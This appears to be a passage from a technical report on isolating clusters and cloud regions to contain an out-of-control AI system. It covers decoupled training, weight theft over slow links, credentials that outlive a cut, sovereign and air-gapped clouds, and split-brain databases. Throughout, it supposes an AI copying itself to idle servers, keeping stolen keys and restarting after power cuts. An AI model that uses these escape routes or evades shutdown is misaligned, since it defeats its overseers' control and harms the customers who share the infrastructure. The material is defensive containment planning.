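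*SPICE* (2026) instead gets a similar result by sending less than a twentieth of the usual data in each message. In its test, a slow 500 Mbit/s link between two groups of machines reduced the speed of ordinary training by more than two-thirds, while the new method kept most of its speed. The model in its bandwidth tests had only 134 million parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to a frontier model.

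| How the run is organized | One site loses every link | One slow link survives |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | All sites stall and then crash | The run continues, but much more slowly |
| Synchronous and elastic | The other sites continue after a pause | The run slows down, or drops the slow site |
| Decoupled learners | Both sides may continue separately | The run may hardly slow down |

A partial cut achieves very little against a decoupled run. One forgotten 1 Gbit/s circuit would exceed the 0.84 Gbit/s used in Google's simulation. Theft of the weights is also hard to distinguish from slow training traffic, because the learners send out their weights as part of the method. At 0.84 Gbit/s, a 1.05 TB set of weights could be copied out in under three hours. The other sites already hold nearly current copies of the whole model, so cutting off one site can't contain the weights.

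A complete cut may not stop a decoupled learner either. In the published design, the synchronizer sends each learner a measure of the overall run's progress, which the learner uses to determine when training is finished. A learner that lost contact would keep training indefinitely. In practice it might stop, because Google's control software for the chips is on the other side of the cut. Google tested the system against simulated hardware failures, so its results don't establish what would happen after a deliberate disconnection.

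Reconnecting such a learner could be dangerous. The synchronizer gives more weight to a learner that has processed more data since its last update. If the isolated learner had trained alone for 2,400 steps instead of the usual 24, the published formula would give it 100 times the weight of each of its seven peers, or about 93% of the total. This would happen only if the synchronizer merged the learner's model weights before bringing the learner up to date. Google designed the procedure to readmit repaired machines, so operators who have isolated a learner on suspicion should remove it from the run before they restore any link.

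*FoMoE* suggests a design that would help containment. The method applies to mixture-of-experts models, which consist partly of many smaller modules ("experts") and use only a few of them for each token. It places different experts at different data centers instead of giving every site a full copy. An AI system confined to one site would then have only part of the model, and that part might work badly or not at all. The method is meant to save memory and bandwidth, and storing full checkpoints at each site would remove the security benefit.

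### Who else loses service

Separating a cluster usually does far less damage than cutting off a region, which takes every customer's databases, websites and backups offline together. The size of the difference depends on who shares the cluster.

Cutting the front-end network of a cluster dedicated to one developer's job causes the least disruption, because it delays that developer's training and affects almost nobody else. Meta's clusters are dedicated to one company but run many kinds of jobs, including training for the systems that recommend content to its users. If one were cut off, Facebook would probably work as usual, but its recommendations would slowly go out of date. If a cluster also answers users' requests, those users will notice the cut at once unless the developer can serve them from elsewhere without restarting the suspect workload.

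In a shared cluster, one tenant's servers may share a rack with another's. Meta found that a job often occupied only one of the two servers in a rack. Suppose a suspect job uses 384 servers, each in a different rack. Closing the racks' uplinks would cut off 768 servers, half of them running other people's work. Closing only the ports of the 384 suspect servers would spare the others, but it works only if the back-end network also blocks traffic between the two groups. If it doesn't, or if the AI system has already reached other tenants' servers, operators have to cut off the whole cluster, including every tenant.

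A sudden stall can also disturb the power supply. Microsoft's new racks draw about 140 kW each, so 100,000 GPUs in them use nearly 200 MW, and a large part of that load could disappear within seconds if they all stopped together. Microsoft already has to smooth out the power swings that large jobs cause, which it does by storing energy on site, making the GPUs enforce their own power limits, and running extra work on them when activity drops. Operators should make sure these protections keep working after the cut. The extra work uses power too, so a rack that still draws a lot of electricity may have stopped training some time ago.

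## What keeps running inside an isolated region

When operators cut a whole region's outside network connections, its servers keep computing, just as the GPUs in a cluster can keep working without the front-end network. Cloud providers have worked for years to make their regions keep running after losing those connections.

AWS calls this property static stability. Its engineers achieve it partly by avoiding circular dependencies, in which two services each need the other to recover. They also have each data plane keep the last settings it received from its control plane, so it doesn't have to fetch them again.

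A virtual machine that is already running doesn't need the control plane, even to start again after a reboot. Private networks, disks and stored files also keep working without it. Rebooting a suspect machine in an isolated region would therefore do little to stop an AI system whose program starts automatically with the machine.

An isolated region may also have many idle machines, because AWS advises customers to keep spare capacity. In its example, a customer that needs six machines runs nine across three availability zones, so that six remain if one zone fails. Once users outside the region can't send requests, many of these machines are idle, and an AI system with access to them would have more computing power than before the region was isolated.

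Anyone with valid credentials might also be able to launch new virtual machines, because the control planes that launch them are inside the region and should still accept requests.

### What runs out, and when

Some of an isolated region's dependencies fail or expire, but most of these losses affect the people managing the region more than the programs already running there.

The identity system is the most important system that keeps running. According to AWS's *Resilience in Amazon Identity and Access Management*, all the commercial regions share one identity control plane, in Northern Virginia, which handles customers' changes to permissions. It sends each change to every region, and each region checks requests against its own read-only copy of the settings. A region that loses contact with Virginia keeps approving requests based on the last settings it received.

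If responders cut off the Ireland region and then delete a stolen access key, the key still works in Ireland because the deletion can't reach it. They should revoke stolen credentials before the cut and confirm that the region has received the change, which usually takes seconds. If model weights may already be leaving the region, responders should cut first and block the machines that use the key. Northern Virginia is an exception because the identity control plane is inside the region. Administrators there could still revoke a key after the cut, but an AI system with an administrator's credentials could also create new ones.

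Programs in an isolated region can still read and write existing files, but customers may be unable to change some settings in S3, AWS's storage service. AWS warns that a failure in Northern Virginia could block these changes in other regions, and isolating a region could have the same effect. The affected settings include the rules on who may read the files and Object Lock, which can stop anyone from deleting them for a set period. Responders who want to protect logs with Object Lock should turn it on before isolating the region.

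How long software can run without a license check varies. Some programs check only at installation, while others contact a license server every few minutes. Azure Local, Microsoft's software for running Azure services on a customer's own hardware, has a related requirement. According to the *Azure Local FAQ*, the usual version must contact Azure at least once every 30 days. If it doesn't, nobody can create new virtual machines until contact resumes, but existing ones keep running normally.

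The table puts these dependencies in order of how soon they could cause trouble. Where it names no provider, the figures are typical values.

| Time after the cut | Dependency | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Changes to permissions and some storage settings | They may fail at once, except in Northern Virginia | AWS |
| Minutes to a day | Names of outside computers | Saved addresses expire, though the computers are unreachable anyway | Typical |
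| Hours | Temporary credentials already in use | They often expire within 1 to 12 hours, and programs have to request new ones | Typical |
| Days | New temporary credentials | The region can issue them for at least 24 hours | AWS |
| Days | Azure Local's contact with Azure | After 30 days, nobody can create new virtual machines | Microsoft |
| Days to months | Certificates, which computers use to prove their identity | Public website certificates issued since March 2026 last up to 200 days; internal ones vary widely | Industry rule |
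| Months | Clocks | A server that drifts by 1.7 seconds a day would take almost six months to be five minutes off, a common limit for login systems | Calculation |
| No stated limit | Running machines, stored files and the internal names of machines | They continue | AWS |
| No limit | Long-term access keys | They continue to work | AWS |

Clocks constrain an isolated region even less than the table suggests, because large providers commonly keep accurate reference clocks in their regions. An expired certificate breaks only the connections that check it, and a program that controls both ends of a connection can skip the check.

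Nothing in the table would stop a model that is already in memory. Staff could lose access before the AI system does, because AWS recommends that people use temporary credentials but guarantees them for only a day after a region is cut off. It also warns that people may be unable to sign in to its management website and that some physical security keys may fail. An AI system with a stolen long-term key would have none of these problems. Operators could keep a few long-term emergency keys offline in a safe, and test them in a region that has lost contact with Virginia.

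Edge sites with their own internet connections, such as Amazon's Local Zones, could stay online when their parent region is isolated, but their control planes are in that region. If operators cut the link between the two, machines in the Local Zone keep running and the usual tools for stopping them can't reach them. Operators should therefore stop any suspect machines in the Local Zone before cutting the link, or disconnect the Local Zone from the internet as well.

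### A region meant to survive alone

The AWS European Sovereign Cloud removes the dependence on Virginia. According to AWS's *Design approach*, written before the launch, it has its own identity, account, billing and DNS systems, and its own root certificate authority, the organization that ultimately vouches for its certificates. Staff there should be able to revoke a stolen key or replace an expired certificate long after the region is cut off, but an AI system that had taken over an administrator's account could also keep creating keys.

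According to LeMagIT's *AWS EU Sovereign Cloud : l’étendard de la « souveraineté » technique est disponible*, Amazon also promises in its customer contract that this cloud can run "indefinitely" on its own, but it is hard to know whether Amazon can keep that promise.

Amazon tested part of the promise on October 24, 2026, in an exercise that Becker's *AWS* (2026) had reported the day before. For several hours, staff switched off both of the cloud's links to Amazon's global infrastructure: the backbone and a system that transfers limited operational data. Amazon announced that customers' applications kept running normally and users could still reach their data, as the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported in *AWS* (2026).

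However, the traffic that normally uses the backbone went over the public internet instead, and customers' private lines stayed connected. An AI system inside the region would have had internet access throughout. The exercise was roughly the reverse of the third degree of isolation, which cuts the internet connections and leaves the backbone. It is good evidence that the region can run for a few hours without Amazon's other regions, but it didn't test whether the region can work without the internet. It was also too short to reveal dependencies that cause failures only after a day or a month.

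The results also come from Amazon itself. ETN's Finnish report *AWS todisti* attributes the claim of uninterrupted service to the company. AWS says independent auditors have examined the cloud's separation from other regions. Theirs was a "Type 1" audit, which assesses the design and implementation of controls at one point in time, so it doesn't establish how the region would perform during a long disconnection.

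When the cloud opened in January, Claudia Plattner, president of Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, said disconnected operation still had to be tested, according to heise's *Amazon's EU Cloud*. In April the BSI published criteria for cloud autonomy, which are not binding in themselves (arc42's *C3A* summarizes them). One criterion requires the provider to test disconnection from its non-European operations at least once a year and document the results. The agency's vice president, Thomas Caspers, said providers wouldn't be able to run such offerings "completely decoupled for years to come", according to heise's *BSI defines when a cloud is truly sovereign*. In the English translation, this could mean that the offerings couldn't last for years alone or that they wouldn't be ready for years, but either would be hard to reconcile with "indefinitely".

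The BSI also insists that nobody outside should be able to control the cloud or shut it down, even through a software update, according to *AWS European Sovereign Cloud startet* (2026). Europeans want this protection in case the American government orders Amazon to switch the cloud off. If the design works, Amazon's engineers in the United States also couldn't stop a dangerous AI system running in that cloud. They would have to persuade the European staff to stop it, so both groups should agree in advance on how to make and verify such a request.

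### Clouds that are always disconnected

An air-gapped cloud runs without any connection to the public internet or to the provider's ordinary cloud. Microsoft offers this through an add-on to Azure Local called disconnected operations. The add-on runs the control plane at the customer's site, so the customer can create and manage machines without contacting Azure. The usual connected version can go only 30 days without contacting Azure, but Microsoft describes the add-on as suitable for permanent disconnection.

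Customers who use the add-on need much more hardware because they have to host the whole control plane themselves, according to an analyst firm's report (Directions on Microsoft, 2025). *Disconnected Operations for Azure Local* (Gaynor, 2026) also mentions licensing restrictions and a limited choice of services. Microsoft's FAQ refers to license renewals, so a license could still limit how long a site can go without contact. An opinion piece in Computer Weekly dismissed the February 2026 release as "a controlled-access preview" because Microsoft decides who may buy it.

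An older Microsoft product, Azure Stack Hub, can also run disconnected. Dell, which sells hardware for it, lists what stops working, including links to online documentation and direct downloads from Microsoft's software marketplace. Losing these features is inconvenient for administrators, but it wouldn't interrupt a model that is already installed.

Google sells a comparable product, Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, designed to run permanently without a connection to Google or the internet. Amazon runs separate regions for US intelligence agencies, which the Cloud Security Alliance lists as another AWS partition. Versions of Claude run in Amazon's classified clouds, which is good evidence that a frontier model doesn't need the public internet to operate. These clouds still connect to classified government networks, and someone has to bring in software updates.

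An air-gapped site has no internet connection to cut in an emergency. If an AI system there gets out of control, the operators can still separate it from the site's other machines and any private networks, but otherwise they have to stop the computation.

### When to stop the computation as well

Leaving the machines on preserves the evidence in their memory, such as the model's recent inputs, the passwords it was using and any commands in progress. But the AI system keeps overwriting memory as it works, and it may be able to alter the logs. Older logs can also be lost, because machines that normally send their logs to another region may have to store them locally after the cut, and many programs delete their oldest logs when space runs short. Investigators should therefore copy what they need within the first few hours.

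Pausing a virtual machine, which stops its programs but keeps its memory intact, is often a good compromise. Many providers' host software can do this, but it usually isn't possible on a server that the customer rents whole, and it may lose the contents of the GPUs' memory.

Keeping the region running also protects other customers. If the operators leave private lines connected, a hospital or factory with its own line can keep using its systems in the region. Customers who have lost contact still avoid the damage a sudden power cut can do to a database. The operators also don't have to restart thousands of services in the right order afterwards.

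An AI system inside an isolated region could still encrypt customers' databases, delete backups or copy itself to idle servers. Whether that risk is acceptable depends mainly on how many machines and credentials the system has.

In nearly every case, operators should at least hold the scheduler and block new virtual machines in the affected accounts. This erases no evidence and keeps the system from easily expanding. They should also stop the suspect machines themselves if any of these is true:

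- The AI system can reach other customers' data, the backups or the controls for the building's cooling.
- It has administrator credentials that the operators can't revoke inside the region.
- The operators have reason to think that a path out is still open.
- Investigators already have the evidence they need.
- Staff may soon lose access. On AWS, that means deciding well before the first 24 hours are up, unless the emergency keys work.

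If the operators trust the control plane, they can use it to stop particular machines. If the AI system may control the servers or the control plane, technicians should cut the power to the racks the system is running on. Turning off the whole region makes sense only if the system could be on almost any machine and the harm it might do inside the region is worse than the harm the shutdown would do to every customer there.

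A brief power cut may not be enough to stop an AI system, because many servers start automatically when power returns, and their virtual machines may then restart without the control plane. Technicians should keep the racks switched off until they have removed or disconnected the disks that hold the system's programs.

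## Services that fail elsewhere when a region is cut off

Cutting off a region takes its customers offline and can also stop people from managing systems in regions that are still connected. How far the harm spreads depends on the region. Among Amazon's commercial regions, cutting off Northern Virginia would probably do the most damage, because several worldwide services have their only control plane there.

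### Functions that Amazon runs in one region

Most of these services are statically stable, so losing the control plane stops changes but not ordinary work. The table shows what the other commercial regions would lose and keep. It is based on a list that AWS published in 2022 and revised in 2023.

| Service | Control plane | What other regions couldn't do | What would continue |
|---|---|---|---|
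| Identity | Northern Virginia | Create users, or change passwords and permissions | Checks on existing users |
| Accounts and company-wide policies | Northern Virginia | Open or close accounts, change policies | Enforcement of existing policies |
| DNS | Northern Virginia | Add or change names | Answers to lookups, health checks |
| Content delivery, with its firewall and certificates | Northern Virginia | Change settings, delete outdated copies | Delivery of web pages and files, certificate renewal |
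| File storage | Northern Virginia | Create or delete buckets (the containers for files), change many of their settings | Reading and writing files |
| Global Accelerator, which directs users to a region | Oregon | Change each region's share of the traffic | Existing routing and health checks |
| Network Manager | Oregon | Manage private networks centrally | Traffic on those networks |
| Recovery switches for moving users between regions | Oregon | Set up new switches | Use of existing ones, through servers in five regions |

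Losing the ability to change DNS records would cause the most trouble. When a customer creates a load balancer (which shares requests among machines), a managed database or certain other common resources, AWS has to give the resource a new DNS name. A company that lost its systems in Northern Virginia and tried to rebuild them in Ireland could launch virtual machines there, but it couldn't create the load balancer or database they need. It also couldn't redirect its users by editing its DNS records. Automatic redirection based on health checks would still work, and AWS advises customers to rely on that and to build everything they need for recovery in advance.

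Some systems depend on Northern Virginia only because nobody has changed a default setting. AWS's customer guide *Reducing Control Plane Dependencies in US-EAST-1* says programs built with AWS's standard tools request temporary credentials from Northern Virginia unless someone sets them to use their own region. If Northern Virginia were cut off, a program in Frankfurt with the default setting would run normally until its credentials expired, perhaps a few hours later. AWS's sign-in service for company staff also goes through Northern Virginia by default, even if the company has set it up in another region.

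Microsoft Azure customers keep their resources in resource groups, and each group has a home region that stores its records. If operators cut off that region, the group's machines in other regions should keep running, but the customer may be unable to change them. Isolating almost any Azure region could therefore cause small problems in many others. Google copies much of its control data to every region. In June 2025, this copying spread a faulty policy record worldwide within seconds, which crashed the software that checks requests to Google's services. Because of these copies, isolating one Google region might do little harm to the others, but Google would have to confirm that for each system.

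### The October 2025 outage

AWS has published reports on 18 major outages since 2011, and 11 of them name Northern Virginia or use its older label, US East. That is partly because the region is Amazon's oldest. The latest of those 11 outages is the best evidence of what other regions lose when Northern Virginia fails.

Shortly before midnight Pacific time on October 19, 2025, a software fault emptied the region's DNS record for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. Programs could no longer find the database's address, so they couldn't open new connections to it.

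AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to two programs that maintain these records. The Planner writes plans that list which load balancers should receive traffic. The Enactor puts the plans into effect, and a separate copy runs in each of three availability zones. That night one Enactor was unusually slow. While it was still working through an old plan, a second Enactor applied a much newer one and started deleting outdated plans. The slow Enactor had checked only at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, so it overwrote the new plan with its old one. The second Enactor then deleted the old plan, which was now active, and every address in the record disappeared. None of the Enactors could repair this, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

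They identified the problem within 50 minutes and restored the record at 2:25 a.m. But customers in Northern Virginia had problems during three overlapping periods.

| Pacific time | What failed |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. | New connections to DynamoDB |
| 2:25 a.m. to 10:36 a.m. | Launches of new virtual machines, which had also been failing earlier |
| 5:30 a.m. to 2:09 p.m. | Some connections through load balancers |

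Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy throughout. The second period began because the program that manages AWS's physical servers depends on DynamoDB. The program holds a "lease" on each server and has to check in with the server every few minutes, which requires DynamoDB. Without it, the leases gradually expired, and AWS doesn't place new virtual machines on a server without a lease.

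When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to renew the leases across the whole region. There were so many leases that attempts timed out, and the retries made the queue longer. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting the program's computers, and by 5:28 every server had a lease again. Another backlog then delayed the network settings for new machines. Health checks on the load balancers wrongly marked some of these machines as broken and took working capacity out of service. The whole event lasted about fourteen and a half hours, although the original fault had lasted less than three.

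Some customers of Redshift, AWS's service for analyzing large amounts of data, waited even longer. Credentials on some Redshift machines expired during the outage, which triggered an automated process to replace those machines. New machines were failing to launch, so the affected databases stayed unavailable. AWS restored the last of them more than 28 hours after the outage began.

For about an hour and a half, many customers couldn't sign in to AWS's management website, including people whose systems ran in regions far from Virginia. Over nearly the same period, Redshift customers in every region couldn't run queries with ordinary AWS user accounts, because the software looked up their user groups in Northern Virginia. AWS called this a defect. AWS's support site moved to another region as planned, but a faulty subsystem then blocked legitimate users, so customers couldn't open a support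 case for almost three hours.

The Redshift defect matters to anyone planning to isolate a region because AWS's list of dependencies didn't include it. A published list gives only the minimum, and the provider may not know about the other dependencies until the region is unreachable.

Northern Virginia stayed connected throughout the outage. Websites on existing machines there could still serve their users unless they needed one of the failed services, whereas isolation from the internet and the backbone would cut off every website in the region. DynamoDB tables with copies in other regions caught up within seven minutes of the repair, but after an isolation they would have to catch up on everything written during the cut. The sign-in trouble, which lasted an hour and a half, would continue for as long as the region stayed isolated.

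The October outage is useful evidence of how isolating a region would harm other regions. But isolation would probably disrupt the region's internal systems less than the outage did, because DynamoDB would still have its address and the leases wouldn't expire.

### The loss of Amazon's Gulf regions

Amazon lost most of two regions in 2026 because of war damage. On March 1, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, objects struck an Amazon data center in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire. The fire department shut off the power and the generators (404 Media's *amazon data centers on fire after iranian missile strikes on dubai*). Amazon later confirmed that drones had hit two of its UAE sites directly and that a nearby strike had damaged a site in Bahrain (Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026)).

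The strikes disabled two of the three availability zones in the UAE. The third kept running, but customers couldn't launch new machines anywhere in the region, according to TahawulTech's *AWS says recovery ‘many hours away’ after power disruption hits ME-CENTRAL-1*. The region's file storage and DynamoDB also had high error rates, because both run across several zones.

Amazon's estimates of the recovery time kept growing. On March 2 it expected recovery to take "many hours" in the morning and "at least a day" in the afternoon, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of Amazon's status messages about Bahrain. By March 3 Amazon was strongly recommending that customers move out of both regions. On April 30 it said recovery would take several months, and its status page listed 31 disrupted services, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East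 cloud operations to take months* (2026).

*War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) names some of the companies that lost service, including three large banks (Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank), the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan, and Careem, a ride and food delivery app that many people in the UAE use. It also refers to global disruption, but every company it names serves the Gulf. This is consistent with AWS's published description of its architecture, which does not list either region among those that host global control functions.

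Companies that could move to another region recovered quickly. Careem moved overnight and reported a full recovery the next day, according to *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* on the Czech site Centrum.cz. The business news publisher EnterpriseAM also moved its website and restored missing data by hand from its own computers. Christian explains that the law often requires government agencies, banks and healthcare providers to keep their data inside the country. Those bound by such laws couldn't restart abroad and had to wait.

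Customers who move to a neighboring region can face disruption there too. On March 2, with the UAE region badly damaged, the software company Kong was moving services to Bahrain's two healthy zones (Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026)). Drones disrupted the Bahrain region again later that month. By April 1, databases that the company MongoDB ran there for customers had stopped working, and nobody could move them or restore their backups, according to MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026).

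In September Amazon announced that it couldn't recover data customers had kept only in Bahrain. It said the damage exceeded what its multi-zone services are designed to withstand (Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026)). Data held only in one of the three UAE zones was also lost, and Amazon was still working on the other two. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* quotes Amazon as saying that most customers had resumed operations in other regions. In late October neither region was fully back, and Amazon's next update on Bahrain was due in early 2027 (EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026)).

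Isolation doesn't destroy anything by itself, so customers should get their data back when the region is reconnected. But they would have less time to prepare than Bahrain's customers, who had about three weeks between the first damage and the second disruption and could copy much of their data out. After a region-wide cut for an AI emergency, customers could use only what they already had elsewhere. An AI system might also turn up in the region they had moved to, and they would then lose service a second time.

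Amazon's forecasts were wrong by months, even though it could inspect its buildings. Operators who isolate a region also won't know at first how long the investigation will take, so they should estimate the harm from an hour, a day and a month of isolation before deciding whether to do it.

### Estimating the harm before a cut

A useful estimate has to include four things: the customers in the region, the other regions that depend on it, the essential services it supports, and the spare capacity elsewhere. Three of them can go into a rough calculation, measured in servers' worth of work:

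Disruption = D − min(p × D, S) + q × N

D is the amount of work the region does, and p is the share of it that customers could restart elsewhere within the period. S is the spare capacity in other regions, which limits how much can restart. N is the amount of work in all other regions, and q is the share of that work that would fail because it needs something in the isolated region.

The table applies this to two regions of an invented provider for a one-day cut. Region A hosts the provider's global control functions and Region B doesn't.

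| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Work in the region (D) | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Share that could restart elsewhere (p) | 10% | 40% |
| Spare capacity elsewhere (S) | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Work that restarts | 90,000 | 40,000 |
| Work in the region that stays offline | 810,000 | 60,000 |
| Work in other regions (N) | 2,000,000 | 2,800,000 |
| Share of it that fails (q) | 5% | 0% |
| Work that fails in other regions | 100,000 | 0 |
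| Total disruption | 910,000 | 60,000 |

Cutting off Region A causes about 15 times as much disruption as cutting off Region B, although Region A is only nine times as large. Part of the difference is work that fails in other regions. The rest arises because a smaller share of Region A's work can be restarted elsewhere. After a cut, Region B's customers can still create load balancers and change DNS records, so many of them can rebuild in another region. Region A's customers lose those tools and can use only standby systems that were complete before the cut.

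Better preparation would help Region A's customers only until the spare servers elsewhere ran out. If 40% of their work could restart elsewhere, it would need 360,000 servers, but only 150,000 are free. In the UAE, customers who moved from the first damaged zone to the healthy ones already faced delays when launching some types of machine. Spare capacity can also be the wrong kind, since an idle web server can't replace a GPU.

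For a longer cut, the operators would have to change the percentages. Over a month, more customers could rebuild, which would raise p, but credentials and certificates would expire in other regions, which would raise q. If q reached 30%, Region A's isolation would disrupt 600,000 servers' worth of work elsewhere. Operators should be skeptical of the zero for Region B because it covers only known dependencies. A drill like Facebook's storm tests would be a good way to look for unknown ones.

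Providers can measure D, S and N from their own records, but they can only guess at p unless they ask customers whether their standby systems work, ideally after a test. A guess is good enough to compare possible cuts. If blocking one tenant or separating one cluster would probably contain the AI system, providers can use the estimate to see how much harm that choice would avoid. Isolating one availability zone is another option, because AWS designs its regional services to survive the loss of a zone. Events in the UAE showed that these services may not survive the loss of two zones out of three.

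### Essential services and exceptions

The number of servers a service uses is a poor guide to how essential it is, because a hospital's records may need only 20 machines while a video game needs 20,000. Operators should keep a separate list of essential customers that records how long each one can manage without the region, whether it has a standby system, and whether the law prevents it from using one abroad. Operators often don't know what their customers' machines do, so they have to collect this information before an emergency.

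Some customers on the list will ask to keep a connection open after the cut. Every such exception gives the AI system a possible way out, because the operator is then filtering traffic on that connection instead of blocking all of it.

| Service | What the exception would allow | Risk it adds | Safer alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity changes (Region A) | New settings sent to all regions | An AI system with administrator credentials could give itself access in every region | A link that carries only revocations, each approved by two people |
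| Sign-in for other regions (Region A) | Requests in and replies out | An accomplice could exchange messages with the AI system | Customers switch to their own region's sign-in address beforehand |
| DNS changes (Region A) | New records sent worldwide | The AI system could redirect a customer's users or publish information | No changes, with redirection through existing health checks |
| Hospital records (either region) | A private line to the hospital | The hospital's own internet connection could become a way out | A recent copy of the records at the hospital |
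| Bank payments (either region) | Messages to other banks | The AI system could send fraudulent payments or hide information in real ones | A standby at another provider in the same country |
| Government records (either region) | A private line to government offices | The offices' internet connections could become a way out | Legal permission, given in advance, to keep an encrypted backup abroad |

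The identity exception is the most dangerous and also the hardest to refuse. If credentials have leaked, administrators in other regions can't revoke them while Region A is isolated. A link that carries only revocations would solve most of this problem. An AI system that gained control of the link could lock people out of their accounts but couldn't give anyone new access. The provider would have to build and test the link in advance. Without one, operators should revoke suspect credentials before the cut if they have time.

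Region B needs fewer exceptions, and most of its customers would not need one if they kept a standby elsewhere. The problem is harder for organizations that must keep their data in the country and have no second provider there. The Gulf's regulators had to deal with this after the damage was done. Regulators elsewhere could decide now whether to accept an encrypted copy abroad in an emergency, and who would hold the key.

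Operators can wait until after the cut to open some approved exceptions. A hospital that can work on paper for eight hours doesn't need its connection in the first hour, when responders know least about what the AI system has reached. Responders can use the delay to check the hospital's machines before the connection is opened for a fixed time, with someone watching the traffic.

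## Split-brain and unsafe failure in systems that span the cut

Many customers keep copies of one database in several regions so that losing a region doesn't stop their work. If operators isolate one of those regions, its copy can no longer exchange changes with the others. Suppose a hospital keeps copies of its medication records in Ireland and Frankfurt, and the operators isolate Ireland but leave customers' private lines up. A doctor on a private line changes a dose in the Irish copy. A minute later, a nurse looks up the dose in the Frankfurt copy. Because the change hasn't reached Frankfurt, the database there can either return the old dose, which is wrong, or return an error until it can connect to Ireland again.

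If both copies keep accepting changes, the result may be split-brain, a failure in which two disconnected parts of a system each act as the one in charge. Programs that start jobs, control doors or run machines can fail in similar ways.

### What the CAP theorem says

In 2000 the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that no web service can guarantee all three of consistency, availability and partition tolerance (CAP). Two years later Gilbert and Lynch proved the conjecture for precise definitions of the three properties in *Brewer’s Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*.

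Consistency means the system behaves as if a single computer handled requests one at a time, so a read that begins after a write has finished returns the written value or a newer one. Availability means every request that reaches a working computer eventually gets a response. Partition tolerance means both guarantees hold even if the network loses any number of messages. Under the CAP theorem, no algorithm can provide all three, even for a single stored value.

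The proof divides the computers into two groups, G<sub>1</sub> and G<sub>2</sub>, and assumes that the network loses every message between them. A client writes a new value in G<sub>1</sub>, and availability requires the write to finish. Another client then reads the value in G<sub>2</sub>, and availability requires an answer. But the computers in G<sub>2</sub> have received the same messages as if nothing had been written, so they return the old value, which breaks consistency. Giving every computer a clock doesn't remove this conflict, but it lets a system give correct answers whenever all messages arrive and risk returning old values only when some are lost.

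The CAP theorem proves less than people often assume. In *A Critique of the CAP Theorem*, Kleppmann (2015) points out that it sets no deadline for a response, so a service that takes a week to answer still counts as available. Availability in this sense also differs from uptime. A database that accepts changes only through one main copy can run for years with hardly any downtime and still fail the definition, because a client cut off from the main copy can't write.

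The theorem also doesn't require the whole system to stop. One side of a cut can keep working correctly as long as the other side refuses requests. Gilbert and Lynch explain in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* that different parts of a service can also make different choices. A shop might let customers browse an old catalog but refuse their payments. Some services avoid the problem entirely because their computers don't need to coordinate, such as Gilbert and Lynch's example of a service that returns the first 100 decimal places of π. Copies of an AI model that answers questions from fixed weights can likewise keep answering on both sides of a cut.

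### Five replicas and a majority

When a network is cut, many databases let only the side with a majority of replicas continue. With five replicas, a change is committed only after three have stored it. Any two groups of three share at least one replica, so two separated groups can't both commit changes.

| Where the five replicas are | Who can accept changes after the cut |
|---|---|
| Three inside the isolated region, two outside | Only the isolated side |
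| Two inside, three outside | Only the outside |
| Two in each of two regions, isolated separately, and one elsewhere | Nobody |

The first case is the problem in an AI emergency, because the isolated region holds the official copy of the data and customers everywhere else can at best read old data. An AI system in that region with stolen database credentials could keep making changes that the software treats as valid, because the majority rule counts replicas regardless of which side the operators trust.

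Changes in progress when the link is cut cause trouble in all three cases. Suppose a customer outside sends a payment to the isolated side and gets no reply. The database may have recorded the payment before the link went down, or the payment may never have arrived. If the customer's program tries again through another system, it may pay twice.

### Leases and fencing

Databases of this kind usually elect one replica as leader, and all changes go through it. If the cut leaves the leader with the minority, the majority elects a new one, but the old leader may not notice for some time. It can't get enough replicas to approve a change, but it can still answer reads from its own copy. Those answers become wrong once the new leader starts accepting changes.

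A leader could check with a majority before every answer, but this is slow. A lease avoids the delay by letting the leader act alone for a fixed time, and the leader has to reach a majority to renew it. After a cut, the old leader can keep answering until its lease runs out, so the new leader waits that long before confirming any changes. *LeaseGuard*, by the MongoDB researchers Davis, Demirbas and Deng (2025), reports that this wait makes data in the TiDB database unavailable for 10 seconds after an election. Their design lets the new leader answer most reads immediately and store new changes during the wait, but it still can't confirm those changes until the old lease expires.

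Programs also use leases to control shared resources, such as a file that only one program may write to at a time. A lease alone isn't enough to enforce this. Kleppmann (2016) describes a program that freezes, sometimes for minutes, while it holds a lease, and then writes to the file without noticing that the lease has expired. Checking the time just before writing doesn't solve this, because the program could freeze between the check and the write.

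Fencing is the usual remedy. Each new holder of the lease gets a higher number, called a fencing token, and sends it with every request. In an example from the database company Hazelcast, the first client gets number 1 and freezes, a second client takes over with a higher number, and the storage service rejects the first client's requests when it resumes. The developers of etcd, a database that many clusters use for their settings, stress that the storage service itself has to check the numbers.

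Fencing is incomplete when a cut separates the old holder from the new one. If the storage service is inside the isolated region with the old holder, it never receives the new holder's number, so it keeps accepting the old holder's requests. Fencing therefore protects resources outside the region, but the copies inside can keep changing.

Leases also depend on computers following the protocol. Kleppmann notes that an algorithm designed for computers that fail only by crashing may break its guarantees if some of them deviate from it. An AI system that controls the old leader's server could ignore the lease or slow the clock. The cut keeps it from misleading clients outside, but it could still mislead customers with private lines into the region.

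### GitHub, October 2018

GitHub, the code-hosting company, had 24 hours and 11 minutes of degraded service after a 43-second network cut. According to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018), technicians replacing faulty optical equipment disconnected the company's main data center on the US East Coast from its network hub there at 22:52 UTC.

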